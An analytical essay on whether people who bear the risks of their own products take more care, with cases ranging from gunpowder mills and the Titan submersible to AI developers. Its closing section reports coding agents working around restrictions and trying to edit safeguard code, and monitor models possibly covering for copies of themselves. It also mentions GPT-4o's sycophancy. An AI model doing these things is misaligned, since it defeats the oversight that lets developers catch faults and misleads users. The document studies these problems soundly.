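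On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, results were slightly worse but waits were much shorter, which seemed a good trade. Customers disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks. Most customers had stayed on the new default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it. Staff who knew the product well could have switched it back with one command, so they had less reason to mind.

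The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and dogfooding. Even when Anthropic was looking for the cause, it took more than a week to find.

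Some staff had been running a different build, and Anthropic promised that more of them would use the exact public version in future instead of the one it uses to test new features. An experiment that ran only on its internal servers had also made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers missed the bug even when they tested the public version, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

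The third change was an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline in its evaluations and released it on April 16. A wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. A drop that small is hard to notice in daily work. If an agent that completed 80 of every 100 tasks now completes 77, its user will probably blame the extra failures on harder tasks or bad luck.

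### When testers noticed and the company shipped anyway

OpenAI staff had noticed something odd about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

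OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how experienced staff talk to each new model before release to get a feel for it, which the company calls "vibe checks". These checks are closer to evaluation than to reliance, because the staff's own work doesn't depend on the answers, but like reliance, they let people notice things that nobody listed in advance. Some testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its pre-release checks included no test for it.

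The new version had done well on the standard evaluations, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' hunches. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, also thought it was the company's biggest mistake.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to like being flattered. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also been used to train the update, and OpenAI thinks they probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI would not have suffered much from the fault in its own work, since an engineer whose code gets too much praise can still see whether it runs. The people most at risk were those asking for personal advice, a use that OpenAI said had been much less common a year earlier. The company has since promised to let warnings like the testers' block a launch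 even when the metrics look good.

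## Producers who used their own dangerous or doubtful products

Employees who use their own company's software usually risk nothing worse than lost work. In more dangerous trades, some producers have risked their lives by using their own products, and others have made an effort to avoid theirs. Their experience is a harder test of the five conditions for discipline.

### The du Ponts and their gunpowder mills

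In 1802 Éleuthère Irénée du Pont founded the DuPont company to make gunpowder on Brandywine Creek in Delaware. He built his house on a high bank overlooking the mills, and five generations of his family lived there, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Points of Interest*.

The family built the mills expecting some of them to blow up. The magazine American Heritage describes small buildings, spaced well apart, each with three walls of thick stone. The roof and the fourth wall, which faced the creek, were light timber, so an explosion would burst out over the water instead of wrecking the next mill. The company forbade smoking and kept its horses unshod so that their hooves wouldn't strike sparks.

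The mills still had 288 explosions between 1802 and 1921, or about one every five months, which killed 228 people, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Mill Explosions*. William Hulbert du Pont writes in *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills* that only 60 of the explosions killed anyone and that the five worst caused 107 of the deaths. The mills' walls and spacing may explain why about four out of five explosions killed nobody, though some mills may have been empty at the time.

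The family suffered too. The founder's father died in 1817, shortly after fighting a fire at the mills all evening. The next year a chain of explosions killed 34 people and injured the founder's wife so badly that she never fully recovered. The founder's son Alexis died in 1857 after an old mixing box he was helping to remove hit a stone wall and caught fire. A great-grandson of the founder, William Kemble, died in 1874 in one of the company's Pennsylvania mills, and a grandson, Lammot, died in 1884 at its dynamite plant in New Jersey.

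Kemble's death is the best evidence that this danger made the family more cautious, though it is hard to say by how much. He was working in a stamping mill, where heavy pestles pounded the ingredients together and could overheat them. After he died, his uncle Lammot closed the last of the company's stamping mills. But the company was already replacing them with rolling mills, which were much safer and made better powder, so the death probably only hastened the change.

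Money could also explain the building design. The explosions of 1818 would have ruined the founder if a Boston merchant hadn't given him more time to pay for a large order of saltpetre. An owner who lived in Paris would have had the same financial reason to keep the mills apart. A light timber wall protected the neighbouring mills much better than it protected the man working inside.

Du Pont, the founder, was away on the day of the 1818 disaster. His daughter Eleuthera, describing it more than 40 years later, said that a workman had stopped one of the mills because its machinery was making a strange noise. The superintendent, who had been drinking, accused him of laziness and ordered him to start it again, although the workman told him that du Pont would never have allowed such a risk. The superintendent then walked home and had scarcely reached his door when the mill exploded, killing the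 four men in it. Her account supports the idea that people make worse decisions when someone else will bear the harm, but as du Pont's daughter she was not a neutral witness.

Lammot du Pont's death suggests the opposite. He was trying to recover the acids used in making nitroglycerin, and he knew that the mixture became dangerously sensitive if it stood overnight. He had once seen a single drop explode when it hit the ground. When a batch began to fume, he stayed to save the experiment, then retreated to the foot of an earth bank where he had always said a man would be safe. The explosion buried him under the bank and killed five other people. His cousin Francis believed that the company's old method would have prevented the explosion.

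The danger didn't keep the mills from yielding to commercial pressure either. They were running around the clock to fill orders for the Mexican War when an explosion killed 18 people in 1847, according to Invention & Technology. The owners' presence may even have helped keep dangerous work going. William Hulbert du Pont suggests that men stayed partly out of loyalty to owners who worked beside them, and partly because the company gave widows pensions and housing. Workers who trust their employers for working beside them may accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

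### Parachute riggers

The US Army's parachute riggers pack parachutes for other soldiers. When the Army formed its first airborne unit in 1940, paratroopers looked after their own parachutes, but specialists later took over the work. By tradition, every rigger must be ready to jump with any parachute that any rigger has packed, according to Estrada (2013), an Army public affairs writer.

Few jobs connect care and survival as closely as parachute rigging. If a rigger packs a parachute badly and then jumps with it, the mistake shows within seconds, and the rigger is the one who falls. Packing a parachute properly takes only 20 minutes to an hour, according to Air University's *Army Parachute Riggers Strive for Safe Landings*. A rigger who might have to use any of the parachutes has to pack them all carefully to be safe.

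Even so, riggers jump with very few of the parachutes they pack. One full-time rigger told Air University that he packs 15 a day, which comes to nearly 1,000 in three months. DVIDS's *Riggers practice parachute packing quality control* describes a unit whose riggers make a test jump every quarter. A rigger who packed at that rate and jumped once a quarter would use about one in 1,000 of his own parachutes.

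Suppose rushing adds a 1 in 100 chance of fatal failure to each parachute. A rigger who rushed them all and jumped with one at random would add 1 in 100 to his own chance of dying that quarter, far too much to accept for some free time. But if rushing added only 1 in 100,000, he might well accept it. If a hundred riggers made the same choice, they would kill about one soldier every quarter. On these invented figures, the rigger's own danger is enough to prevent gross carelessness but may not prevent small lapses.

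It also matters who picks the parachute. The riggers in the DVIDS account spent the days before their test jump packing the parachutes they would use. The jump tested whether they knew how to pack a parachute, but they could have packed those more carefully than the rest. The riggers' pledge, as the equipment supplier Capewell prints it, is stricter, because they promise to "stand ready to jump with any parachute which I have certified". A commander could hold them to this by choosing the parachute at random.

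The Army doesn't rely on the riggers' fear alone. Each parachute goes through 13 checks, the last of them at the airfield. The Army's descriptions of the job don't include failure rates, and even a very low rate wouldn't show how much was due to the tradition and how much to the inspectors.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, which had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. Stockton Rush was the company's chief executive, co-founder, main investor and chief pilot. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four people with him.

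The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) documents serious warnings that Rush received over several years. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. Rush replied in a meeting that their ideas of the correct way to work were "fundamentally opposite". OceanGate fired the director four days later, and sued him after he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. That spring, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices. He phoned to object and said he was leaving their association.

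Rush was willing to risk his own life. In December 2018 he took the Titan down alone to 3,939 metres, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The following April, the owner of another submersible joined a test dive and heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He warned Rush by email that the hull might be getting weaker there, and asked what would make him stop diving. Rush answered that he planned as many as five more dives, partly to collect more data on the noises.

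In May 2019, less than six months after the dive that had supposedly validated OceanGate's hull, a pilot found a crack in it about four feet long. The company's director of engineering refused to approve that year's trip to the Titanic, but Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate fired the director, told its customers that the problem was the support ship, and retired the hull only after further tests confirmed the damage. An employee with the authority to say no had prevented a disaster, while Rush, who would have been on board, tried to overrule him. Rush left the engineering post vacant for the 2023 season.

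OceanGate had a warning about the second hull too. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from its 80th dive. When a contractor raised this and other safety concerns, an OceanGate director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. Sensors showed the hull behaving differently after the bang, but OceanGate plotted the strain against time instead of depth, which hid the change.

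Rush believed that the sensors would warn him of a failure early enough to escape it. An engineer from the University of Washington told the US Coast Guard that the system was meant only to help people check between dives whether the hull was still fit to use, never to predict an imminent failure during a dive. OceanGate never aborted a dive because of the system's warnings.

By then the company was running out of money. Rush advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the implosion, and it asked employees to go without pay for a while. The company left the Titan outdoors for most of a Canadian winter, although a cover would have cost only $1,750. It also hired a cheaper ship that had to tow the submersible, and towing made inspections at sea almost impossible.

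The US Coast Guard considered the deaths preventable. It blamed poor design and testing, continued use of a damaged hull, too much faith in the sensors, and a workplace where people feared losing their jobs if they spoke up. It concluded that Rush ignored the 2022 warnings mainly because of financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence. If he had survived, it would have asked the Justice Department to consider a criminal investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticised OceanGate's engineering and its analysis of the sensor data.

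Rush risked his life every time he boarded the Titan. He misled customers about how thoroughly OceanGate had tested it, but he kept diving in it, so he presumably believed it would bring him back. His own dives probably strengthened that belief, because each safe return looked like further proof that the hull was sound, even though repeated dives may have been weakening it. The Coast Guard found that his confidence also spread to employees and customers. Passengers can easily take a chief executive's willingness to board his own submersible as proof that it is safe, when it only shows that he sincerely believes so.

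### Farmers who grow their own food separately

Some Chinese farmers grow food for their families separately from the crops they sell, usually with less pesticide. Researchers call this "one family, two systems". Zhou and Fang (2017), in *Multiple Rationality*, report that about 62% of 827 households in six provinces did it. They argue that farmers feel less responsible for people who are more socially distant, so farmers take the most care over their own family's food, less over what they give to neighbours, and the least over what they sell to strangers.

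Other surveys have produced very different figures. *Investigating the “One Farm Household, Two Production systems” in Rural China* (Zhang, Jin and Zheng, 2016) surveyed randomly selected fruit and vegetable growers in Shandong province and found that only 56 of the 747 who completed the survey, or 7.5%, ran two systems. Its definition even includes farmers who do the reverse, selling expensive organic produce and eating cheaper food themselves. The paper also cites a national survey that found 34%. The practice clearly exists, but no single estimate of how common it is deserves much weight.

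Zhang and colleagues explain the practice with a simple model. Let z be the quality of a crop, p(z) its price and c(z) the cost of growing a unit of it. A profit-maximizing farmer improves the crop for sale until a little more quality would add as much to the cost as to the price, or p′(z) = c′(z). But buyers can't detect pesticide residues, even after eating the food, so extra quality adds nothing to the price (p′(z) = 0) and the farmer meets only the minimum standard that inspectors enforce. For the family's food, the farmer weighs the cost against the benefit to the family, and often chooses higher quality.

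In the Shandong survey, 92% of farmers thought pesticides could make food less safe, but 18% used highly toxic or banned ones. Those who did were 8 to 28 percentage points more likely to run two systems, depending on the statistical method. Knowing about the harm seems to have led some of them to protect their families while they continued to sell the same produce.

Growing their own food on separate plots partly protects farmers from the pesticides they spray on crops for sale. Fang and Liu (2018), in *Pesticide-related Food Safety Risks*, surveyed 417 farmers in one county in Yunnan province and tested 776 vegetable samples for two common classes of pesticide. They detected residues in 6.1% of samples from private plots, 13.7% of those from commercial land and 12.7% of those from markets. They think the private plots would have been cleaner if heavy spraying on the commercial fields didn't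 pollute the surrounding environment. A farmer therefore still suffers a little from his own spraying, but a separate plot removes much of his selfish reason to spray less.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets each case against the five conditions. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| | Harm reached the person deciding | It showed soon enough to learn from | They used the same version as others | They judged the risk correctly | Fixing the fault cost less than living with it |
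|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The du Ponts | Yes | Yes, though the cause often stayed unknown | Yes | Usually | Yes for simple rules, less clearly for slowing production |
| Parachute riggers | Yes, when they jumped | Yes | Only if they couldn't choose the parachute | Probably | Yes |
| Rush | Yes | Yes, through years of warnings | Yes | No | Not in the short run, for a company short of money |
| Chinese farmers | Only through what they ate | No | No | Mostly | No, because a separate plot was cheaper |

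Exposure to the risks of their own products seems to have worked best against faults that were quick, visible and personal, such as a spark from a horseshoe or a badly folded parachute. It failed when Rush misjudged the hull and when the farmers could eat crops from a different field.

But these cases can't show how often exposure works, because people remember them for their outcomes. Suppose 1,000 submersible companies have chief executives who go on every dive, and another 1,000 have chief executives who stay ashore. If going along makes chief executives much more careful, the first group might have 10 fatal accidents and the second 50. Every chief executive who dies in his own submersible will still come from the first group, because the others were never on board. The Titan therefore shows that exposure isn't always enough, but it is no evidence that exposure doesn't help.

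The du Pont mills have the opposite problem, since the example comes from a company that survived long enough to have a museum and a careful count of its explosions. If the Boston merchant had insisted on his money in 1818, the founder would have been another powder maker who lived beside his mill and lost everything, and few people would now cite him. To find out whether exposure makes people more careful on average, researchers need to compare many people who do the same work but differ in whether they bear the results.

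## Studies of doctors, estate agents and financiers who bore the results themselves

Economists have made comparisons of this kind by studying estate agents who sold their own homes, physicians who gave birth, doctors who decided whether to follow medical rules when they were the patients, and bankers and mortgage managers who stood to lose their own money. These people all knew more about the product than an ordinary customer and had a personal stake in it, which is roughly the position of a developer that relies on its own model.

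### Estate agents selling their own homes

American estate agents usually earn a small percentage of the sale price, so they gain little by holding out for a better offer. Suppose an estate agent keeps 1.5%, and ten more days on the market would add $11,100 to the price of a $300,000 house. The owner would get nearly all of the extra money. The estate agent would get about $167, which may not be worth ten more days of phone calls and viewings. In the terms used earlier for accidents, the estate agent's share of the loss from selling too cheaply is only 0.015, but it rises to 1 when the house is their own.

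*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared sales of estate agents' own homes with sales they handled for clients, adjusting for recorded differences between the houses. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, the price difference is $11,100. Clients got their money sooner, but at 5% interest, having $300,000 for an extra 9.5 days is worth only about $390.

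The weakest assumption is that houses that look alike in the data are alike. Estate agents may be good at spotting underpriced houses or know which repairs buyers will pay for, so some of the 3.7% may come from owning better houses. The longer wait is weak evidence against this, since a better house at the same asking price should sell faster. But if agents also asked more for their better houses, that could explain both the higher price and the longer wait.

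If the result is even roughly right, estate agents knew how to get a higher price but often didn't do it for clients. They had a reason to wait for a better offer only when selling their own homes.

### Physicians giving birth

A physician who gives birth is a slightly different case, because she is a patient who knows nearly as much as her obstetrician and doesn't perform the caesarean herself. American obstetricians often earn a fee for each procedure, typically $380 to $500 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, although a caesarean takes less time on average. This gives them a financial reason to recommend surgery in doubtful cases, and most patients in labour can't tell whether the advice is sound.

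In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) matched California's birth records for 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors. They studied 582,528 first births to mothers aged 24 to 45 in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Of these births, 3,286 were to physicians. They adjusted for age, race, education, local income and many medical risks.

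In hospitals where caesareans paid more, mothers who were physicians were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have one than comparable mothers, whose rate was 29.1%. All of the difference came from caesareans that the obstetrician decided on after labour had begun, when the guidelines are vaguest and there is no time for a second opinion. Physicians' choice of hospital explained part of the difference, but a gap of 1.7 points remained between mothers in the same hospital.

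Texas's records name the attending obstetrician for some years. Among mothers with the same obstetrician, those who were physicians were still about 2.5 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean, though this estimate is less precise. The gap suggests that obstetricians treat patients differently depending on how much the patients know. Physicians whose specialties related to childbirth or surgery had a caesarean rate about 4 points below that of non-physicians, compared with only about 1 point below for other physicians.

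California also has hospitals that belong to a health insurer, which pays most of its doctors a salary and bears the cost of every operation. These hospitals have a financial reason to avoid caesareans. The rates in the table are not adjusted for the mothers' age or health.

| | Hospitals where caesareans paid more | Hospitals owned by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician mothers | 27.4% | 31.0% |
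| Other mothers | 29.1% | 26.1% |

After the adjustments, the rate for mothers who weren't physicians was 4.9 points lower in the insurer's hospitals than in the others, while the rate for physicians was about the same in both. For mothers who weren't physicians, how the hospital paid its doctors made more than twice as much difference as being a physician would have. The finding about physicians in the insurer's hospitals is based on only 520 births, so it could be fairly inaccurate.

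Physician mothers also seem to have had better care, not just less surgery. Where caesareans paid more, they had fewer serious tears and infections than other mothers in the same hospitals (each by a little over one percentage point), and their hospital charges were 2.6% lower. But lower caesarean rates aren't always a good sign, since mothers who weren't physicians had more tears and haemorrhages in the insurer's hospitals.

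All this can be credited to knowledge only if physicians don't differ from other educated mothers in some way the records miss. Johnson and Rehavi checked several possibilities. For instance, if physicians avoided surgery because time off work costs them a lot, self-employed women should avoid it too, but they don't. Johnson and Rehavi couldn't rule out professional courtesy, meaning that obstetricians pay closer attention to colleagues. The difference between specialties makes courtesy less likely as the whole explanation, unless obstetricians are most courteous to the doctors they work beside.

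Doctors and estate agents got better results for themselves than for their clients. Obstetricians who would have questioned a caesarean for themselves were willing to work in a system that gave more of them to other mothers. So a producer's use of its own product doesn't by itself improve what customers get. Mothers' treatment differed with how much they knew and how doctors were paid where they gave birth.

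### Doctors and the rules that protect other people

Doctors don't always follow medical advice. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used records covering the whole population of Sweden to see who followed 63 official guidelines on prescription drugs, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain antidepressants during pregnancy. Of the 5.9 million people to whom at least one guideline applied, about 149,000 were doctors or had a partner, parent or child who was one.

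People with a doctor in the close family followed such guidelines 50.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for similar people without one. The gap was 8.4 points for doctors themselves, and fell to 1.8 points when Finkelstein and colleagues left out the doctors and looked only at their relatives. If people broke the guidelines mainly because they didn't know or understand them, doctors' families should have followed them more often than other people.

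Income is unlikely to explain the gap. In most occupations, families with higher incomes followed the guidelines more, so doctors' high incomes should have raised their adherence. Doctors' comfort with taking drugs doesn't fully explain the gap either. They and their families do take more drugs, but the gap was about the same for guidelines that recommend a drug as for those that warn against one.

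Finkelstein and colleagues think part of the answer is that expertise makes people confident enough to ignore a rule they don't believe is in their interest. Two of their findings fit this. Among the pregnancy guidelines, the gap was smaller for drugs ruled out altogether than for drugs women may take when clearly necessary. Across all the guidelines, the gap was widest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points, compared with 2.1 for pregnancy.

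Under the antibiotic guidelines, patients should start with a drug that kills a narrow range of bacteria. A broader drug may seem a safer choice to the patient, but heavy use of broad drugs breeds resistant bacteria, which harm other people later. A doctor with a sore throat who takes the broad drug gets whatever benefit there is, while nearly all of the harm falls on strangers. Economists would therefore expect experts to break this rule more than any other.

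This is only suggestive, because doctors' families were also less likely to follow guidelines that protect only the patient, which selfishness can't explain. The records also show what people collected from the pharmacy but not why. Guidelines won't suit every patient, so some of the doctors may have been right to ignore them. But Finkelstein and colleagues cite recent research in which patients did worse when practitioners departed from prescribing guidelines, so some of the doctors were probably overconfident.

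A study of the American military by Frakes, Gruber and Jena found that physicians were only slightly better than other personnel at avoiding care of little value. This seems at odds with the results on childbirth. One possible reason for the difference is that a mother feels the effects of an unnecessary operation within days, while someone who takes a needless pill may never notice that it did no good.

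### New England bankers and their wives' property

Doctors and estate agents deal mostly with outcomes they see often. Bankers can go years without finding out whether they were careful enough, which makes them a closer match for the developer of a risky technology.

In early nineteenth-century America, a wife's property generally came under her husband's control when they married, and his creditors could often take it. States then began to pass laws that protected it. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when such laws limited the liability of newly married bankers. Two men with the same job in the same state could have different amounts to lose, depending on whether they had married before or after the law.

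A banker may take more risk when his creditors can't touch part of his household's wealth. Suppose he and his wife each bring $10,000 to the marriage, and he is considering a loan with an even chance of earning him $12,000 or leaving him $20,000 in debt. If his creditors can take everything, he loses $4,000 on average and should turn the loan down. If they can't touch his wife's half, the most he can lose is $10,000, and he gains $1,000 on average. The loan is equally risky in both cases, but in the second his creditors bear half of the possible loss.

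Koudijs and colleagues found that, much as in the example, banks whose managers had married after the law changed borrowed more relative to their own capital. These banks also made more risky loans and more fraudulent ones, and were slower to admit that loans had gone bad. They lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878.

The delay in admitting losses concerns what bankers know as well as what motivates them. A banker with less to lose has less reason to look for bad news or act on it. For the same reason, an AI developer with little at stake might be slow to investigate an odd result from one of its agents.

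The comparison is fair only if the date of a banker's wedding was otherwise unrelated to how much risk he liked to take. That is questionable, because men who married after a law were probably younger on average than those who married before it, and younger men may have been more willing to take risks anyway. But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability fell the most, and youth alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Of these studies, this one provides the best evidence that bearing the harm makes people more careful.

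Waikar (2018), summarising the research for Stanford's business school, connects it with the current debate over bank regulation. The connection is looser than it sounds, since few bankers today would lose their spouse's savings if their bank failed. Senior bankers usually have shares at stake.

### Chief executives and mortgage managers before 2008

Many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bankers who gambled with other people's money. If they were right, banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth invested in them should have performed better during the crisis.

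*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found that banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to the shareholders' before the crisis did no better during it than other banks, and there was some evidence that they did worse. This was true of both share prices and accounting profits. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses, which critics had blamed for reckless lending, did no worse than other banks.

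The chief executives also kept their shares before and during the crisis, and lost huge amounts of money as a result. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that the executives had hedged with trades that would pay out if the shares fell. People who knew that a crash was coming would surely have sold their shares or hedged.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe another reading of the same losses, the managerial incentives hypothesis, which holds that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. According to research they quote on Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, the structure of the executives' payoffs is a reason to take this possibility seriously. An executive who collects $150 million in bonuses and share sales over several good years, and then loses another $100 million when the remaining shares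 become worthless, still comes out far ahead.

Owning shares can also encourage risk-taking, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $5 from shareholders and $95 of borrowed money. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing $10. The shareholders gain $10 if the gamble succeeds, but if it fails they lose only their $5 and the lenders lose the other $5. The gamble has an expected return of zero overall, but the shareholders can expect to gain $2.50. A chief executive who thinks like a shareholder may therefore take more risk than one who wants to keep a salary, even with accurate beliefs about the danger.

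So the chief executives' losses can't show whether they misjudged the risk or took it knowingly. This is the main weakness of using those losses as evidence on whether people take more care when they bear the results themselves. A better test would be a decision in which bankers risked their own money, could not earn a bonus and could not share the loss with a bank's lenders.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how mid-level managers in securitised finance bought and sold their own homes. Their business was bundling mortgages together and selling investors a claim on the payments. If these managers had known in 2004 to 2006 that house prices were about to collapse, they would have had good reason to sell their homes, or at least to put off buying bigger ones. On average, they neither timed the market nor acted cautiously.

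In a preliminary draft from 2012, Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers had done better than people with no special knowledge of the mortgage business. Real estate lawyers had done better than the managers. The researchers concluded that their findings cast doubt on the popular view that Wall Street employees had knowingly ignored the danger.

All of this assumes that house purchases reflect people's views of the housing market, but people also move because of a new job or a second child, and someone who expects prices to fall may still not want to rent for three years. An average can also hide a minority who saw the crash coming. The managers were mid-level, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what the chief executives believed. Still, if insiders had generally known of the bubble, that knowledge should have shown in how they handled what was probably their largest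 investment.

### Risks that people recognise and risks that they misjudge

Liability seems to have restrained New England bankers in the 1870s, whereas owning shares did little to restrain bankers before 2008. This is most likely because the New England bankers understood their risks and the later ones didn't. As in the earlier worked example, someone who underestimates a risk can bear all the harm and still take too little care.

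The New England bankers faced familiar dangers. Any banker of the time knew that more debt made a bank easier to ruin, and a manager who makes a fraudulent loan usually knows that it is fraudulent. The mortgage managers of 2005 apparently shared a belief that house prices would hold up, and they invested their own savings accordingly. With a larger stake they would have had more to lose, but no more reason to think they were likely to lose it. Stockton Rush made the same kind of error when he trusted the Titan's hull, but the housing bubble shows that a whole industry can make it at once.

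This explanation combines studies that weren't designed to fit together, and none of them measured both what bankers believed and what they stood to lose. The kind of stake could also explain some of the contrast. A New England banker whose wife's property was exposed had more to lose and nothing extra to gain, while a chief executive's shares could rise as well as fall. The home purchases are the main reason to think that beliefs mattered a great deal, because neither bonuses nor losses that fell on the bank's lenders can easily explain them.

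The New England bankers probably didn't foresee the Long Depression, but those with more at stake came through it better, apparently because they had borrowed less and lent more carefully. Liability can therefore give some protection against problems people don't foresee, as long as they respond to it with precautions that work against many kinds of trouble.

### Which results apply to AI developers

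The New England result should apply fairly well to faults that AI developers already know about. Their staff have seen agents crash jobs and write insecure code, and can guess how much a worse failure would harm the company. Developers are therefore likely to take more care when more of their own work is exposed to such a failure.

Relying on its own systems may even help a developer guard against some faults that nobody has seen yet. A developer that is afraid of losing its codebase might keep good backups, limit which systems an agent can reach and require a second approval for anything irreversible. These precautions would limit the damage from many faults, familiar or not, just as borrowing less limits a financier's losses. But they wouldn't help much against an agent that quietly distorts the results of safety research, because backups are only useful if someone notices that the current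 files are wrong.

A New England banker could lose his family's property, but an engineer or executive at an AI company won't lose a house because an agent deleted a database. Those who own shares in the company are in a similar position to the bank chief executives. Their shares fall if the model causes a disaster and rise if it gets ahead of its rivals, so owning more shares could make them more careful or less.

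The housing bubble is the more worrying precedent for the worst harms. The mortgage managers misjudged house prices despite having decades of data on them, whereas nobody has data on how often a highly capable AI model causes a catastrophe. Staff who use the same model every day, and talk mostly to colleagues who use it too, could easily come to share a belief that it is safe. Months without an accident would strengthen that belief, just as rising prices reassured people in 2005.

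Unlike the mortgage managers, several leaders of AI developers have warned in public that AI could be catastrophic, so they haven't overlooked the danger. But a person who believes that AI is dangerous in general can also believe that the model now running on the company's servers is fine, and only the second belief affects the company's immediate decisions. The real estate lawyers' better results are a reason to have outsiders check that belief, although the lawyers may have done well because they knew local property deals, not because they saw the bubble.

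The results for estate agents apply only to some kinds of care. An estate agent bears the cost of being patient again with every client. If an AI developer fixes a fault in the model itself, it can give the improved model to every customer at almost no extra cost, so customers should benefit more from the developer's own use than house sellers do from an estate agent's. But a precaution such as Anthropic's automated code reviewer costs money every time it runs. A developer might pay for that to protect its own code and leave customers to arrange their own reviews, much as estate agents wait the extra ten days only when selling their own homes.

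Customers also have little chance of protecting themselves as the physician mothers did. A physician in labour can tell when the advice she gets is doubtful, but few customers know enough about a model to tell whether its developer has skipped a precaution. A misused model may also harm people who are not customers.

The antibiotic guidelines are the closest parallel to AI harms that fall on outsiders. Suppose a developer's model refuses detailed questions about dangerous viruses. The refusals protect the public, but they are mostly a nuisance to the company's biologists, who are well qualified to argue that they should be exempt. Relying on the model for their research would make them more eager to have the refusals removed. Sweden's government tracks whether doctors follow its guidelines but doesn't require it. A company can be stricter by stopping its staff from switching off a safeguard,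 but only if its managers decide that protecting strangers is worth slowing down their own research.

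## Safeguards that AI companies built after trouble in their own use

Since late 2025, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic have each added safeguards against the AI systems they make and use. These are the best evidence so far that reliance makes AI developers more careful, because the companies' own code and networks were at risk. But customers, new laws and the companies' own convictions could also have led to some of these safeguards. Safeguards that protect a developer may also do little to protect anyone else.

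### OpenAI's watch on its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains that another AI model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and everything it did with its tools. Within 30 minutes the monitor categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity and alerts people who can investigate.

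The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic. In five months it checked tens of millions of sessions and raised moderate alerts on about 1,000 of them, or at most one in 20,000. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real session received the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as sustained scheming.

Most of the trouble came from agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported and some that they hadn't. So daily use exposed faults, but OpenAI would have missed some of them if it had relied only on employees' reports.

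The lack of top-level alerts doesn't prove that there were no serious incidents, because OpenAI admits that it can't yet measure how many incidents the monitor misses in real work. If the monitor caught only one serious case in ten, there would be a 5% chance that it flagged none of 28 such cases.

One reader of the announcement objected that the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's latest models, and that if such a model were scheming, it might not report a copy of itself. The OpenAI researcher who had announced the work agreed that this was a concern. He thought it still made sense to rely mainly on the most capable models, because the misbehaviour OpenAI was seeing came from an obsession with completing the task, not from longer-term goals. He added that several monitors, including older models, check each session.

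This safeguard suits over-eager agents, which have no reason to protect one another, but it is weaker against a model that is hiding something, since older OpenAI models may share some of its faults. Anthropic has the same problem because it uses Claude models to monitor and grade other Claude models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reading records themselves, some chosen at random, and saw no sign that the graders were covering for other models. They also staged situations in which a monitor might overlook another copy's bad behaviour. None of the monitors behaved in a concerning way, but Anthropic concedes that the situations were probably not very realistic.

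OpenAI plausibly built the monitor to protect itself. Its agents can read the code behind some of its safeguards and sometimes try to change it, so a badly behaved agent could do the company a lot of damage. OpenAI is less likely to have built the monitor for its customers, since they can't see how it supervises its internal agents.

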